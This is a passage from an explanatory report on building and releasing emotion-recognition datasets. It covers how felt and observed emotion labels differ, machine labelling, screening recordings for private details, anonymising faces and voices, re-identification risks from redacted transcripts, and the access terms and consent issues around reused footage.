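Liu and colleagues show the gap in charts but don't give its size as a single number. They report that "neutral" is much more common among the shown labels than among the felt ones, and "surprise" is rarer. According to the *Supplementary Materials for "EMER"*, many clips in which people felt surprised carry the shown label "neutral". Timing may explain part of this, because surprise can be over in a second, and a viewer startled once by a magic trick may have had a still face for the rest of the clip.

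The accuracy of their models gives an indirect and misleading measure. From the face alone, a model picked the right shown emotion out of seven 47.0% of the time and the right felt emotion 30.2% of the time. Most of that gap comes from how common "neutral" is among the shown labels, since a model can score well by choosing it often. When each emotion counts equally, the figures are 27.2% and 26.4%, and guessing would score 14.3%.

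The labelling method probably also hides some of the gap between what people felt and what their faces showed. When someone felt happy and the program classified their smile as happy, no expert looked at the clip, though an expert might have judged the smile merely polite. Liu and colleagues also write that the felt labels partly reflect the emotion the organisers meant to induce, so those labels would not be purely the viewers' own reports. Anyone building a similar dataset should have experts label every face without knowing what the person reported, then publish the percentage of clips on which the two labels match.

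### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made the best-known case against treating faces as evidence of feeling in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They argued that people who feel the same emotion don't reliably make the same face. An angry person may scowl, smile, cry or show nothing, and people may also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke. Nor had researchers tested enough cultures and situations to assume that a link found in one holds in others. The review argued that a scowl on its own is a poor basis for concluding that someone is angry, but did not claim that faces carry no information.

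Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal that year with *Mapping the Passions*, which argued that the field had concentrated on six emotions and a few stereotyped faces. In their view, people convey many more emotions, often blended, through the face, voice and body together. A weak link between anger and one textbook scowl would then be little evidence of how informative a whole expression is.

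Cowen and others followed this in 2021 with a study in *Nature* of six million videos from 144 countries. Software found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports events. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But the software had learned to classify expressions from human raters, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A wedding guest may smile from joy, politeness or relief. Cowen later founded Hume AI, whose business depends on reading expressions.

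Also in 2021, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined studies that had measured both emotion and facial movement. The full expression that theory predicts for an emotion appeared in about 13% of cases, and a full or partial one in about 23%. These figures fit Barrett's argument but don't rule out Cowen's point that the predicted expressions may be the wrong ones to look for.

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) studied people working with a robot. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, described the emotion each person seemed to have. Its descriptions were closer in meaning to observers' descriptions (a similarity score of 0.860) than to people's own reports (0.693). The two scores come from separate studies, and memory may explain part of the difference because people reported their feelings only after the robot had finished handing over the object. But the speech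 model that El-Tawil and colleagues trained on observer labels showed the same kind of gap for arousal.

These findings support using faces for limited purposes. Software can learn to predict what an observer will think a face shows, and expressions are regular enough to make this useful for tasks such as animating an avatar. The evidence that anyone can tell what a particular person feels from their face alone is much weaker, especially when the person has a reason to hide the feeling, as BP4D's participants did when they smiled at an actor's insults.

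### Separate labels for words, voice and face

An observer's label also depends on what the observer could see and hear. In *UniC*, Du, Labat and colleagues measured this by having three students at Ghent University label 965 YouTube clips of people giving reviews. The students judged each clip four times: from the transcript, the sound, the silent video, and all three together. They received the versions in shuffled order, never two of the same clip in a row, so that the words would not influence how they judged the face.

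In one clip, a reviewer describes something as "so much fun". The annotator labelled the transcript and the sound as joy, but labelled the silent video, in which the reviewer lowers their eyebrows and glowers, as disgust. The label for all three together was disgust. In another clip, the words seemed neutral, the voice surprised and the face confused, and the combined label was surprise.

Across the dataset, ratings of the transcript were closest to the combined ratings, and ratings of the silent video were furthest from them. This may be partly because Du and colleagues used software to find videos with emotional subtitles and cut every clip to five subtitle blocks, about ten seconds, so the words were likely to express emotion even when the face did not. *EmoMM* (2026) found a similar order in CMU-MOSI, another set of YouTube clips, where agreement with the overall label was 0.80 for text,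 0.73 for audio and 0.65 for video.

The students agreed only modestly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 for the transcript, 0.30 for the sound, 0.33 for the silent video and 0.31 for all three together. Having all three did not make them agree more. In UniC, 811 clips were each labelled by only one student, so for most of the dataset a difference between the voice and face labels reflects one person's judgement.

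The students trained by labelling clips together for about four hours. When they then rated 30 clips independently, their agreement on how positive or negative a silent face looked had risen from 0.11 to 0.34. They may have become better at reading faces, or they may have adopted one another's habits, so high agreement among trained annotators is weak evidence that their labels match what people felt.

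### Wording a label

A label should record who made the judgement, what they saw or heard, and when they made it. The word "annoyed" alone leaves all of this out. These invented labels for the student's ten-second clip show how much such details change what a label means.

| Who judged | What they used | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Her memory, straight after the debate | Reported feeling annoyed |
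| The student | The clip, one day later | Reported, after watching herself, that she had felt annoyed |
| Three annotators | Video without sound | Looked pleased to two of the three |
| Three annotators | Video, sound and transcript | Seemed annoyed to two of the three |
| Speech software, version 2 | Sound only | Voice scored 0.6 for amusement |

Storing each annotator's answer is better than storing only the majority's choice, because later users can still work out the majority and the disagreements aren't lost. The label "looked pleased" is also fairer to the student than "pleased", because it describes only how two strangers saw her, which may differ from what she felt.

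Technical terms need the same care. *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (Sekiavandi, Dixen and colleagues, 2025) describes AFFEC, a dataset of recordings of 73 people watching short clips of actors. After each clip, the viewer rated a "perceived" emotion, meaning what they thought the actor was expressing, and a "felt" one. A developer who took "perceived" to mean how the viewer looked to others would train software on the wrong person's emotion.

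### When software makes the labels

Human labelling is slow. A student took about 55 seconds to annotate a ten-second UniC clip from silent video alone. Software labelled nearly all of the hundreds of hours of conversation in Hume-DaiKon.

For emotion, Tzirakis and colleagues ran Hume AI's own speech model on each stretch of speech. It scored the voice on a large vocabulary of expressions, and the team kept ten that were strongly present and covered a range of valence and arousal, including anger, doubt, boredom and joy. For rapport, meaning how well two people are getting on, they cut each conversation into 30-second windows that started every 15 seconds. They then gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct three things:

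- the transcripts of the four previous windows
- the transcript of the current window
- the eight tags most relevant to rapport from the speech model's description of each voice, such as "monotone" or "energetic"

The language model returned a rapport score from 0 to 1, with a confidence level and one sentence of reasoning. The team then smoothed the scores so they changed gradually. The process worked for 804 of 1,046 conversations, and the rest lacked the necessary data. If the 945 released conversations are among those 1,046, at least 141 of them have no rapport score.

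Tzirakis and colleagues call the rapport scores "pseudo-labels" and explain that continuous ratings by trained people are expensive. That is a fair reason to use software, which is at least consistent. But they report no check of either kind of label against human raters or the speakers' own reports.

A system trained on these labels learns to imitate Hume's speech model and Qwen. If the speech model mistakes a tired voice for a bored one, a system scores higher for repeating the mistake than for labelling the voice correctly. The challenge's stated task is to predict a speaker's "affective state", but a good score shows only that a system can predict the output of other software.

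The results of the challenge's reference systems fit this reading. On a measure where 1 is exact agreement, a system that used only sound scored 0.40 for emotion and 0.68 for rapport. One that used only video scored 0.19 and 0.26, and adding video to sound lowered the rapport score to 0.59. Tzirakis and colleagues suggest, based on the emotion result, that people in these conversations influence each other's emotions mainly through the voice. But neither labelling program used the video. If someone spoke warmly while rolling their eyes, the label reflected only the warmth, so the face could hardly have helped to predict it. The video features also suit this task poorly, because FaceNet was trained to produce similar numbers for the same person whatever their expression.

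The labels for who speaks next are more reliable because software derived them from when each person was talking, which anyone can check by listening. Sound still did better than video on these labels, but the gap was smaller.

Meta also used machine labels, although it had labels from the participants themselves. To let developers adjust the mood of its avatars, Agrawal and colleagues used an internal tool to estimate valence and arousal in every frame of video, then trained the avatars on those estimates. An avatar set to "excited" therefore moves like people the tool scored as excited, who may not have felt excited.

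### What participants hear about their labels

Participants often know they are being recorded but not that someone will judge their feelings. The spoken introduction at Meta's sessions did not mention that trained strangers might search the footage for revealing moments and write down what the person seemed to feel and why. Participants who came back the next day found out because they labelled the same moments themselves.

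EMER's participants rated their own emotions after each film, so they knew about the label for felt emotion. According to the supplement, they learned the study's purpose, procedures and risks beforehand. It also includes the consent form, so later users can check its wording on experts and software. Tzirakis and colleagues do not state whether anyone told Hume-DaiKon's participants that a model would score their voices for anger and boredom. UniC uses videos that reviewers published for people interested in books and films, so there was no session where anyone could have explained the labels to them.

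A few sentences on the consent form would be enough to explain labelling: "People who have never met you will watch short clips of you and write down what they think you were feeling. Software will also label your emotions. Both will sometimes be wrong, and other researchers will see the labels next to your face." The form should also state who employs the annotators, since people may not mind a university student watching them lose an argument but object to a contractor in another country doing so.

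Participants should be able to see their labels too, at least the ones made by people. In the EU, they can normally ask for a copy, although national law may limit this right for research. If the student finds that two strangers labelled her "pleased" while she was being talked over, the team can add her own account beside theirs. This keeps a true record of how she looked to them, without letting later users take it for what she felt.

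## Preparing a release: removing private material and setting access terms

The team now has video, audio, a transcript and a set of labels from the refugee debate, and has to decide which of these files to release. Someone first has to search the recording for any private details the debaters mentioned, such as an illness or a colleague's surname. The team also has to decide how far to disguise the debaters, how to describe the files, and what users must agree to.

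### Searching the footage for private details

Few dataset makers explain how they look for private material. Meta did so for Seamless Interaction, and also published the instructions it gave to its software. Agrawal and colleagues had more than 14,000 hours of raw footage, too much to watch in full, so they checked it in four steps:

1. Software cut a random 30-second clip from each video, and human reviewers checked the clip for private details, offensive material and recording faults.
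2. A language model read every transcript and answered one question about sensitive details and another about offensive material.
3. A video model watched the two participants side by side and answered eight questions, one of which asked whether anyone mentioned a sensitive subject.
4. The team removed an interaction if the reviewers or either model flagged sensitive material in it.

Volunteers at Meta also watched a selection of the flagged clips to check whether the models had flagged them correctly. Altogether, the team removed several hundred hours of conversation.

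Meta reports in its blog post about the release, *Modeling natural conversational dynamics with Seamless Interaction* (2025), that reviewers covered hundreds of hours, with samples from every session. One 30-second clip from each of the 64,739 released interactions would total about 540 hours, consistent with Meta's account. But the average interaction lasts 3.8 minutes, so a reviewer saw only about 13% of it. A surname mentioned at a random moment would usually fall outside the clip, so the two models did most of the searching.

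Removing an interaction whenever anything in it is flagged is a cautious rule. Meta loses only a few minutes of conversation to a false alarm, but a missed home address stays online. A university with 30 debates would lose too much by discarding a whole debate over one sentence, so it would do better to have a person check each flag and cut only the sentences that are private.

The two models did not look for the same things. The table compares the subjects in their instructions.

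| Subject | Transcript model | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, citizenship, ID numbers, transgender or non-binary identity | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal record | Serious charges only | Yes |
| Location | Exact address only | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | No | Yes |
| Ethnicity, politics, union membership | Yes | No |
| Finances | Identifying numbers only | No |
| Physical illness | Severe or embarrassing illness only | No |
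| Mental illness | No | No |
| Names and email addresses | No | No |

The screening could miss mentions of mental illness, which is a serious gap for a dataset about feelings. A recording of a participant telling their partner about their depression could pass both models, because the transcript model's instructions explicitly exclude mental health disorders from what it should flag, and the video model's instructions do not mention health. Moderators were supposed to catch names and illnesses during the session, but the software was meant to find what they missed.

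Under these wide definitions, the video model had to look for any mention of religious holidays or sexual orientation, so conversations in which a family discussed Christmas or a woman mentioned her wife were more likely to be removed. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how much they removed for each topic, so users can't tell which kinds of conversation are missing.

The transcript model was also instructed to consider only sensitive material about the speakers themselves, "not other people in their story". If a participant answered the prompt about unfair criticism with "My manager was drinking again, and she took it out on me", the model should not treat this as sensitive, although colleagues who recognised the speaker's face might work out who the manager was. The moderators' spoken introduction was stricter about this.

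Agrawal and colleagues instructed the transcript model to answer that there was no sensitive information if it was unsure. This is odd because they say they designed the instructions to find as many disclosures as possible, and that a missed disclosure is worse than a false alarm. Instructions with that aim should tell the model to flag doubtful cases. The team may have found that the model flagged too much otherwise, but the paper does not explain the choice. The video model could answer "Unsure", but the paper does not state whether that counted as a flag.

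### How many disclosures could get through

Agrawal and colleagues tested both models against the human reviewers' judgements. The transcript model had an F1 score of 0.84 and the video model 0.91, where 1 is the best possible score. F1 balances precision (P), the share of flags that are correct, and recall (R), the share of real disclosures that the model flags. It is calculated as F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

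For privacy, the most important measure is recall, the share of private material that a model finds, but recall can't be determined from an F1 score alone. An F1 of 0.84 could come from a model that finds all the private material but also flags a lot that isn't private, or from one that flags only private material but misses over a quarter of it. The lowest recall possible for a given F1 is F1 / (2 − F1), which occurs when precision is perfect. That is about 0.72 for the transcript model and 0.83 for the video model.

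Suppose that 650 of 65,000 interactions contained a private disclosure. The 650 is invented because nobody has published the real number.

| Check | F1 | Lowest possible recall | Disclosures missed out of 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript model | 0.84 | 0.72 | about 179 |
| Video model | 0.91 | 0.83 | about 107 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | | 0.95 | about 30 |

The 30 comes from multiplying the two miss rates (650 × 0.276 × 0.165). The human clips might catch about four of those.

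The two models' errors are probably not independent, however, because both have to interpret the same speech, and a mumbled or indirect remark could defeat both. If the transcript model missed everything that the video model missed, all 107 would get through. Subjects that only one model looked for had no second check. But it is also possible that both models missed nothing and that all their errors were false alarms. It is unclear whether the two scores cover only sensitive material or every check, including whether participants' hands stayed in the picture.

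Publishing the software's recall for each subject, meaning the share of disclosures it finds, would resolve most of the uncertainty. Recall is hard to measure because disclosures are rare. If 1% of transcripts contain one, a person would have to read about 5,000 transcripts to find 50 disclosures. A small team could instead insert invented disclosures into copies of its transcripts and count how many the software finds.

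Meta also cites as a safeguard that about a third of the conversations were "scripted" and so less likely to reveal personal details. But that matches the share of the dataset made up of improvised scenes, and actors improvising a quarrel may well draw on a real quarrel of their own.

### Hiding faces

Screening removes private details that people mention, but leaves their faces and voices. The simplest way to hide a face is to blur or cover it, as MOCAS does for some participants. This also hides the expression, so the clip can show that someone leaned back or folded their arms but not that they smiled.

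Covering only part of a face preserves some of the expression but makes the person easier to identify. *NullFace* (2025) presents a method that replaces the face in a photograph with a generated one and can leave chosen parts of the original visible. The paper tests it on 1,000 people from each of two photograph collections, using face-recognition software to look for the original person. The software identified at most about 0.5% of people when the whole face was replaced, but 31% in one collection and 24% in the other when the eyes and nose were left visible. Leaving only the nose visible led to more identifications than leaving both the eyes and mouth visible. This is useful for emotion research, because the eyes and mouth show much of an expression. The test used still photographs, whereas a ten-second video at 30 frames per second lets the software check 300 images.

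Replacing the whole face in every frame protects people better. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) does this for videos of people talking, and reports nearly perfect anonymity while keeping each person's apparent gender and race. The method preserved expressions less well in one of the two test sets, a collection of varied, low-resolution photographs.

Face replacement relies on other software to estimate the person's expression, and mistakes in the estimate can carry over into the new face, which is a serious problem for an emotion dataset. If a student smiles politely when interrupted and the software classifies the smile as happy, the new face will look happy, and later users will be studying the software's estimate instead of her actual expression. A team that replaces faces should therefore have people label the original video first, then label a sample of the altered clips to see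 how often the label changes.

### Changing voices

It is difficult to disguise a voice without losing its emotion because pitch, breathiness and rhythm help to identify a speaker and also express emotion. A 2024 competition asked teams to make speech sound like someone else while keeping its words and emotion. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 36 systems that took part.

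The competition assumed a capable attacker who has several recordings of the speaker and a copy of the software that altered the voice. The attacker alters those recordings in the same way, trains a speaker recogniser on altered speech, and tries to match the voices. The competition measured privacy by the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate when the recogniser wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. A rate near zero means the attacker nearly always succeeds, and 50% means the attacker is only guessing.

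To measure how much emotion remained in the altered clips, the organisers trained a program on original speech from IEMOCAP and had it label them as neutral, sad, angry or happy. The program scored about 71% on unaltered clips, and guessing would score 25%.

The organisers' reference systems show a trade-off between hiding speakers' identities and preserving emotion. The system that hid speakers best raised the attacker's error rate from about 5% to 34%, but its emotion score fell to about 38%. The system that preserved emotion best had an emotion score of about 53%, but it left the attacker's error rate at about 5%, which is no protection. *EASY* (2025) also reports that two of the reference systems hid speakers little better than leaving the speech unaltered, and presents a newer system that did better on both privacy and emotion.

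*Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (2025) examines a common design that separates speech into components such as words, pitch and speaker identity, replaces the identity and recombines them. Emotion isn't confined to one component, so replacing the identity can remove some of it. Because the study focused on emotion, it assumed a weaker attacker than the competition did, one who does not retrain the recogniser on altered speech. A team choosing a tool should check which attacker the tool's published privacy score assumes.

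The competition's organisers tested privacy on people reading audiobooks and emotion on IEMOCAP's ten actors, so the results do not show whether an altered voice is easier to identify when the speaker is angry or tearful. The emotion test also covered only four broad emotions, which leave out most of what a debate contains, such as polite irritation.

### Redacting transcripts

Redaction replaces names, places and other identifying details with blanks or general words. It protects people less than it used to, because software can now search the web for the story a person tells, as well as for their name.

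In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which its software asked professionals how they used AI. Li (2026) studied the 125 interviews with scientists in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* and found 24 that mentioned published work. Using widely available AI tools, Li linked six of those to the exact publication. Some were dissertations, which identify the person because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In a later study of all 1,250 interviews, *AgentDoxx* (2026), a first pass produced a confident guess for 124 people (9.9%). The researchers had not yet removed false matches, so the number of correct matches is probably lower.

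Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and knew not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewing software had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, which many would take as a promise of anonymity.

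Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to find through a web search. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister is harder to find that way, but the people involved will recognise the story and learn how the speaker felt.

Language models can also help with redaction. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses a model to identify the main topic of an interview, keep the details relevant to it, and make the rest more general. In an emotion dataset, the main topic would be the feeling and its cause. "I forgot my solo at the Christmas concert in Bergen" could become "I made a mistake in front of an audience", which keeps the reason for the embarrassment but removes the event and place. The method works less well when the identifying detail is itself the cause, such as losing a job in a scandal that newspapers covered.

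Redacting the transcript achieves little if the words can still be heard, so someone also has to mute them in both speakers' audio files. Even then, lip-reading software might recover a muted name from the video. The transcript's timings are a poor guide to where to mute. Agrawal and colleagues found that WhisperX's timings can be inaccurate for short utterances, which would include a one-word answer that gives a name, so a person should listen to every cut.

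### Releasing measurements without the recording

A team can also withhold the video and release only numbers computed from it. How much this protects people depends on what the numbers describe.

AFFEC, the dataset of people watching clips of actors, takes this approach. *AFFEC Multimodal Dataset*, its page in a university catalogue, lists more than 200 measurements of each face, taken 40 times a second, including gaze, facial muscle movements and the positions of points on the face. Muscle movements are of little use for identifying a person, but detailed positions describe the shape of a face and may help someone match it with a photograph.

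AFFEC's files also include participants' demographic details, which can identify people in a small study. The page lists 72 participants. If they were spread evenly over two genders and 20 ages, each combination would have fewer than two people, so anyone who knew that a friend had taken part might find their row. Reporting ages in bands of five or ten years would reduce this risk and make little difference to most research.

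Seamless Interaction includes measurements as well as video. Its body movement files use the same body shape for everyone, so they don't include a person's height or build, though the way someone gestures might still be distinctive. Meta's guide to the dataset describes another set of numbers only as "Features from hypernetwork processing", so an outsider can't tell from the guide whether those numbers identify anyone.

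Hume-DaiKon's face measurements can be used to identify people, because they come from the face-recognition network FaceNet. Tzirakis and colleagues also give entrants the raw video, so an entrant learns little more about identity from the measurements. But a user who would never post the video might still post the much smaller files of measurements, thinking them anonymous. A dataset made to study expression would lose little by replacing the FaceNet measurements with measurements of muscle movement.

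Combining methods works better than relying on one. For the refugee debates, a team could release muscle-movement data and redacted transcripts to everyone, and let researchers apply for access to the video and sound.

### Describing what is in the files

People who reuse a dataset rely on its documentation to learn what it can show. Other teams could copy how Zhang and colleagues document EmoPhone, their study of students' moods. They recruited 102, 112 and 114 students in its three waves and kept the records of 92, 99 and 106 after removing those with too few answers or too little sensor data. The 297 records come from 282 people, because 14 students took part more than once. If the documentation left out this overlap, a developer could train a model on one wave and test it on another without realising that some of the same people were in both.

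Zhang and colleagues also caution that a model's worse performance on a later year does not necessarily reflect a change in students' emotions, because the students, devices, procedures and labels all changed between years.

Documentation can contain errors. Meta's *Seamless Interaction Dataset*, the guide that comes with the files, gives the size of the test portion as about 500 terabytes, but the whole dataset takes up only about 27. AFFEC's page lists 72 participants, while the paper about the dataset lists 73. These errors are usually harmless, but a user who finds conflicting participant counts cannot tell whether someone has withdrawn.

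For an emotion dataset, the documentation should also include the blank consent form, the screening instructions and the number of clips removed for each subject. Outsiders can see that the transcript model ignored other people only because Meta published its screening instructions. After Li wrote to Anthropic, the company added a note to its dataset's description explaining that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. By 8 January 2026, it had not met Li's requests to take down or hide the dataset, or to explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again.

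### Who may have the files

Makers of emotion datasets set very different terms. MER2026 in the table is a dataset for a yearly competition in emotion recognition.

| Dataset | Who can get it | Main conditions | Can users pass on copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFFEC | Anyone | None | Yes |
| Seamless Interaction | Anyone | Credit the source; no commercial use | Yes |
| MER2026 | Teams that the organisers approve | Academic research and the competition only | Only with written permission |
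| egoEMOTION | Permanent academic staff | A signed data transfer and use agreement | As the agreement allows |

AFFEC uses CC0, a Creative Commons dedication that gives up copyright as far as the law allows. This makes reuse very easy and is reasonable for measurements that identify nobody. CC0 does not cancel participants' privacy rights, because the researchers don't hold those rights. The researchers also have no list of users to contact if a participant withdraws.

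Seamless Interaction is released under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets users copy, share and adapt the files if they credit Meta and do not use them commercially. The licence deals with copyright and does not forbid users to look for a participant's name or imitate their voice. Sony's terms for FHIBE do forbid identifying anyone. Meta cannot revoke the licence for people who keep to its conditions.

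The "non-commercial" condition also restricts less than a participant might expect. It depends on the purpose of the use, not on who the user is, so a company's laboratory can work with the recordings if the work isn't mainly meant to make money. NVIDIA was able to use all 4,000 hours for *DyaPlex*, a research model that generates speech and body movement together. Publishing this kind of research is probably allowed and building the model into a product probably isn't, but knowledge gained from the research can help with the product. The licence does not restrict Meta, which owns the dataset.

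MER2026's organisers approve each request by hand. The team leader names all members, an organisation and a country, and ticks two boxes promising to use the data only for research and the competition and not to pass it on. The organisers reject many requests because the details are in the wrong format, which shows that someone reads the forms but not that anyone checks whether applicants are who they claim to be.

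The terms for MER2026 forbid redistribution and modification without written permission, but the dataset's page is tagged CC BY-NC 4.0, a licence that allows both. A user who sees only the tag could share the files without knowing that the terms forbid it. A strict ban on modification would also stop researchers from cropping faces from frames, which most of them need to do.

Jammot and colleagues set the strictest terms of the four for egoEMOTION. Only permanent staff can apply, so doctoral students, who do much of the work in this field, need a professor to apply for them. This means the team deals with someone who is likely to have a reputation to protect and the same employer in five years. ETH Zurich sends the files with sett, an encryption tool that keeps others from reading them in transit. After the recipient opens the files, only the agreement protects them.

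### Databrary's sharing levels

A small team may not want to judge every application itself. Databrary, the research video repository that the Indiana researchers plan to use, handles access for many teams under agreements between New York University and researchers' institutions. According to Databrary's *Institutions*, only academic, research, government and health bodies with an ethics board that meets standards equivalent to American ones can sign, so a company that sells emotion recognition software can't join on its own.

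Each file has a level that records what the participant agreed to. Databrary's *Definitions* lists five.

| Level | Who can see the file |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The team and its collaborators, because consent is missing |
| Private | The team and its collaborators |
| Authorized Users | Any researcher with access to Databrary, who may not pass it on |
| Learning Audiences | The same researchers, who may also show clips in talks and teaching |
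| Public | Anyone |

The whole collection, which Databrary calls a volume, has its own setting. The team can keep the volume private, show only a description, or share everything except the files marked private. With K-EmoCon, a team could have shared the whole volume, marked 21 videos "Authorized Users" and left the other 11 private.

Under Databrary's "Learning Audiences" level, speakers may record talks that include participants' recordings and put them on YouTube. Participants may expect only a lecture hall audience, so a consent form that uses Databrary's levels should mention this beside the box.

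Databrary's *Specifics* describes other useful safeguards. Every new file starts as private, so no one is exposed if a researcher forgets to choose an access level. Researchers need permission from everyone in the recording, including staff, which would cover the actor who insulted participants in BP4D. When a researcher leaves their institution, Databrary suspends access to other teams' restricted data for them and for the students and assistants working under them.

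One Databrary agreement covers all the shared data and many purposes, so researchers don't have to sign a new contract for each dataset. However, the team that made a recording doesn't decide who sees it or approve each new use. Databrary also doesn't require ethics board approval before granting access. Each institution decides which uses need review, and teaching may not need it. The Indiana researchers plan to limit their videos of children to people with ethics approval, which is stricter than Databrary's rule, so they should tell the families which rule applies.

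Databrary usually holds nothing that links a file to a name. This protects participants if someone breaks into it, but only the original team can then find the files of a participant who asks for deletion. Databrary cannot guarantee that it will retrieve files other researchers have already downloaded, and it tells teams to warn participants of this. Its servers are in the United States, so a European team also has to explain the transfer.

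### What the terms can enforce

Access terms are most effective before a team shares the files. The team can confirm an applicant's job through their university's website, ask about the project, and refuse access. After the download, it relies mostly on the recipient's honesty, because it can't see whether they are, for example, running face recognition on a participant.

If a team discovers a breach, its options depend on the release terms. With a signed agreement, it can cut off access, complain to the user's employer or sue. A university has reason to act on a complaint because its other researchers may lose access too. Under a public licence, Meta could sue someone who sold copies of the footage, but it would first have to find them. Under CC0, the makers have given up the copyright they would need to sue.

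An agreement also binds only the people who accept it, so someone who finds a copy of MER2026 on a file-sharing site has made no promise to the organisers. The participants, who have the most to lose, are not usually parties to the agreement either. They can ask the dataset's maker to act, or use their own rights under privacy law, but they may never learn which users have their recordings. A team can help by publishing the list of approved users, as Databrary does for its researchers.

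Technical limits on copying protect recordings better than users' promises not to share them. If researchers work with the video on the team's own server and can take away only their results, they can't easily keep a copy, though someone could still film the screen. The team has to pay for this access for as long as the dataset is available. A cheaper measure is to hide a different mark in each user's copy so that the team can trace a leak. Meta already puts invisible marks in the video that its avatar models generate, and a similar technique could work for recordings. However, a mark can only help identify who leaked a file after the participant's face is already public.

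## Reusing recordings for a purpose the participants did not foresee

Access terms bind the people who download a recording but do much less for the people recorded in it, who may have expected a different use or may not know that a dataset includes them.

### Footage that people published themselves

The roughly 1,000 speakers in CMU-MOSEI posted their videos on YouTube for ordinary viewers. Researchers turned the videos into an emotion dataset in 2018, and other teams still use it widely. The speakers had no chance to correct the emotion labels given to their clips. Bujnowski, Kuźma and colleagues (2024) report in *SAMSEMO* that an alarming number of these clips have contradictory labels, such as happiness and sadness together, and that some annotators influenced the final labels far more than others.

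Some newer collections use only openly licensed videos. For the dataset GAViD, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gathered 321 YouTube videos released under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit its creator. Every video shows at least two people. The team cut the videos into 5,091 clips of about five seconds, and 108 annotators labelled each group's emotion, its intensity and whether the people were cooperative or hostile.

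There is a good case for reusing Creative Commons videos from YouTube. YouTube applies its own standard licence unless an uploader picks Creative Commons, so these uploaders chose a licence that permits reuse. The footage includes protests, fights and heated arguments that a research team could not ethically provoke, and nobody has to sit through an upsetting recording session. But the footage does not fully reflect real life, because people choose what to post. GAViD, for example, has 2,428 happy clips but only 201 sad ones and 56 fearful ones.

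The main objection is that a copyright licence covers only the rights of whoever grants it, usually the uploader. The text of CC BY excludes privacy and publicity rights. Even if all 321 uploaders appear in their own videos, each appears with at least one other person, and the licence does not show that this person agreed to anything. The caption of one sample clip describes a boss scolding an employee in an office. The scene may be staged, but if it is real, the employee has the most to lose and probably did not upload the clip.

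Kumar and colleagues nevertheless treat the licence as settling the question of consent. They also write that there is "no attempt or risk of individual identification", but they kept only clips in which every visible group member's face was clearly detectable, so anyone with face-search software could try to identify them. The institution's ethics board approved the collection and release, which is more review than many such datasets report, but a board cannot consent for the people in the videos.

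GAViD's terms are also unclear. The dataset is under CC BY, which allows commercial use, but its documentation forbids commercial use, surveillance and profiling. The paper by Kumar and colleagues also lists customer analytics and public safety monitoring among the fields that could benefit. A company that wanted to measure the mood of a crowd could cite the licence and the paper in support, but the documentation would forbid it.

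An uploader who regrets a video can delete it from YouTube, but the clips in GAViD stay on the research repository Zenodo. Releasing only links and labels would avoid this. *EmoS* (2026) does so for two older datasets it relabelled, so users must get the videos from the original source. For its own clips from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili, however, it releases the video files and states that the project holds the distribution rights. If that claim rests only on the clips being openly available, it is weak, because permission to watch a video does not include permission to distribute copies. A dataset of links shrinks as people delete videos, which makes results harder to repeat, but it leaves the speakers some control.

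A licence on a collection doesn't settle the rights in its contents. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio, used film music excerpts that their distributors had released under CC BY. The excerpts came from commercial soundtracks, so the researchers concluded that the licence gave them no rights in the music and used it for research only. Emotion researchers who download web videos could be equally cautious about the rights of the people in them.

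Refusals are also easy to miss. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked a large collection of web images for signs that their owners had restricted their use, including copyright notices, watermarks and information stored in the image files. Each type of sign identified a mostly different set of restricted images. A team that checks only a video's licence field would probably miss a speaker's request, in the description or the video itself, not to copy it.

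Reusing footage is easier to defend when the people on camera expected strangers to reuse it. For the Polish part of SAMSEMO, Bujnowski and colleagues drew partly on proceedings of the European Parliament, where politicians speak for the public record. *Beyond Emotion Recognition* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,451 clips from the free stock video sites Pexels and Mixkit. People who perform for stock footage know that it may be used anywhere, but many of the emotions they show are presumably acted.

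Researchers can collect posts that express real emotions, with the posters' consent, by asking people to donate them. *Donate or Create?* (2025) compared this approach with asking participants to write new posts for the study. Donated posts sometimes contained information about people who had not taken part, and some donors may not have realised how much a post revealed. The team therefore shares the donated posts only on request. Similarly, when an uploader agrees to the use of a group video, that consent does not cover the other people in it.

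### New uses for recordings made with consent

Recordings made with consent are a better starting point, but they can be used for purposes far from what participants were told. Meta's moderators told people in Seamless Interaction that the goal was to study how humans use visual cues in communication. *Exploring Multimodal Turn-Taking Cues in Face-to-Face Conversation using Voice Activity Projection* (2026) used about 400 hours of the recordings for that purpose. Berner, Åström and colleagues trained a model to predict who would speak next, first from sound alone and then with face, eye and body movements added.

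Visual cues slightly improved predictions of whether a person who had paused would continue or the other person would take over. The model that used only sound was 76.4% accurate, and adding visual cues raised this to 78.3%. Facial movements were the most useful, and speakers smiled more when they were about to give up their turn. Berner and colleagues want to use such cues in machines that hold spoken conversations. Participants did not hear about this purpose in the introduction, but few would find it alarming. The paper also prints a still of two participants and has no ethics section. Even if the research fitted the consent form, publishing a face required checking the form separately.

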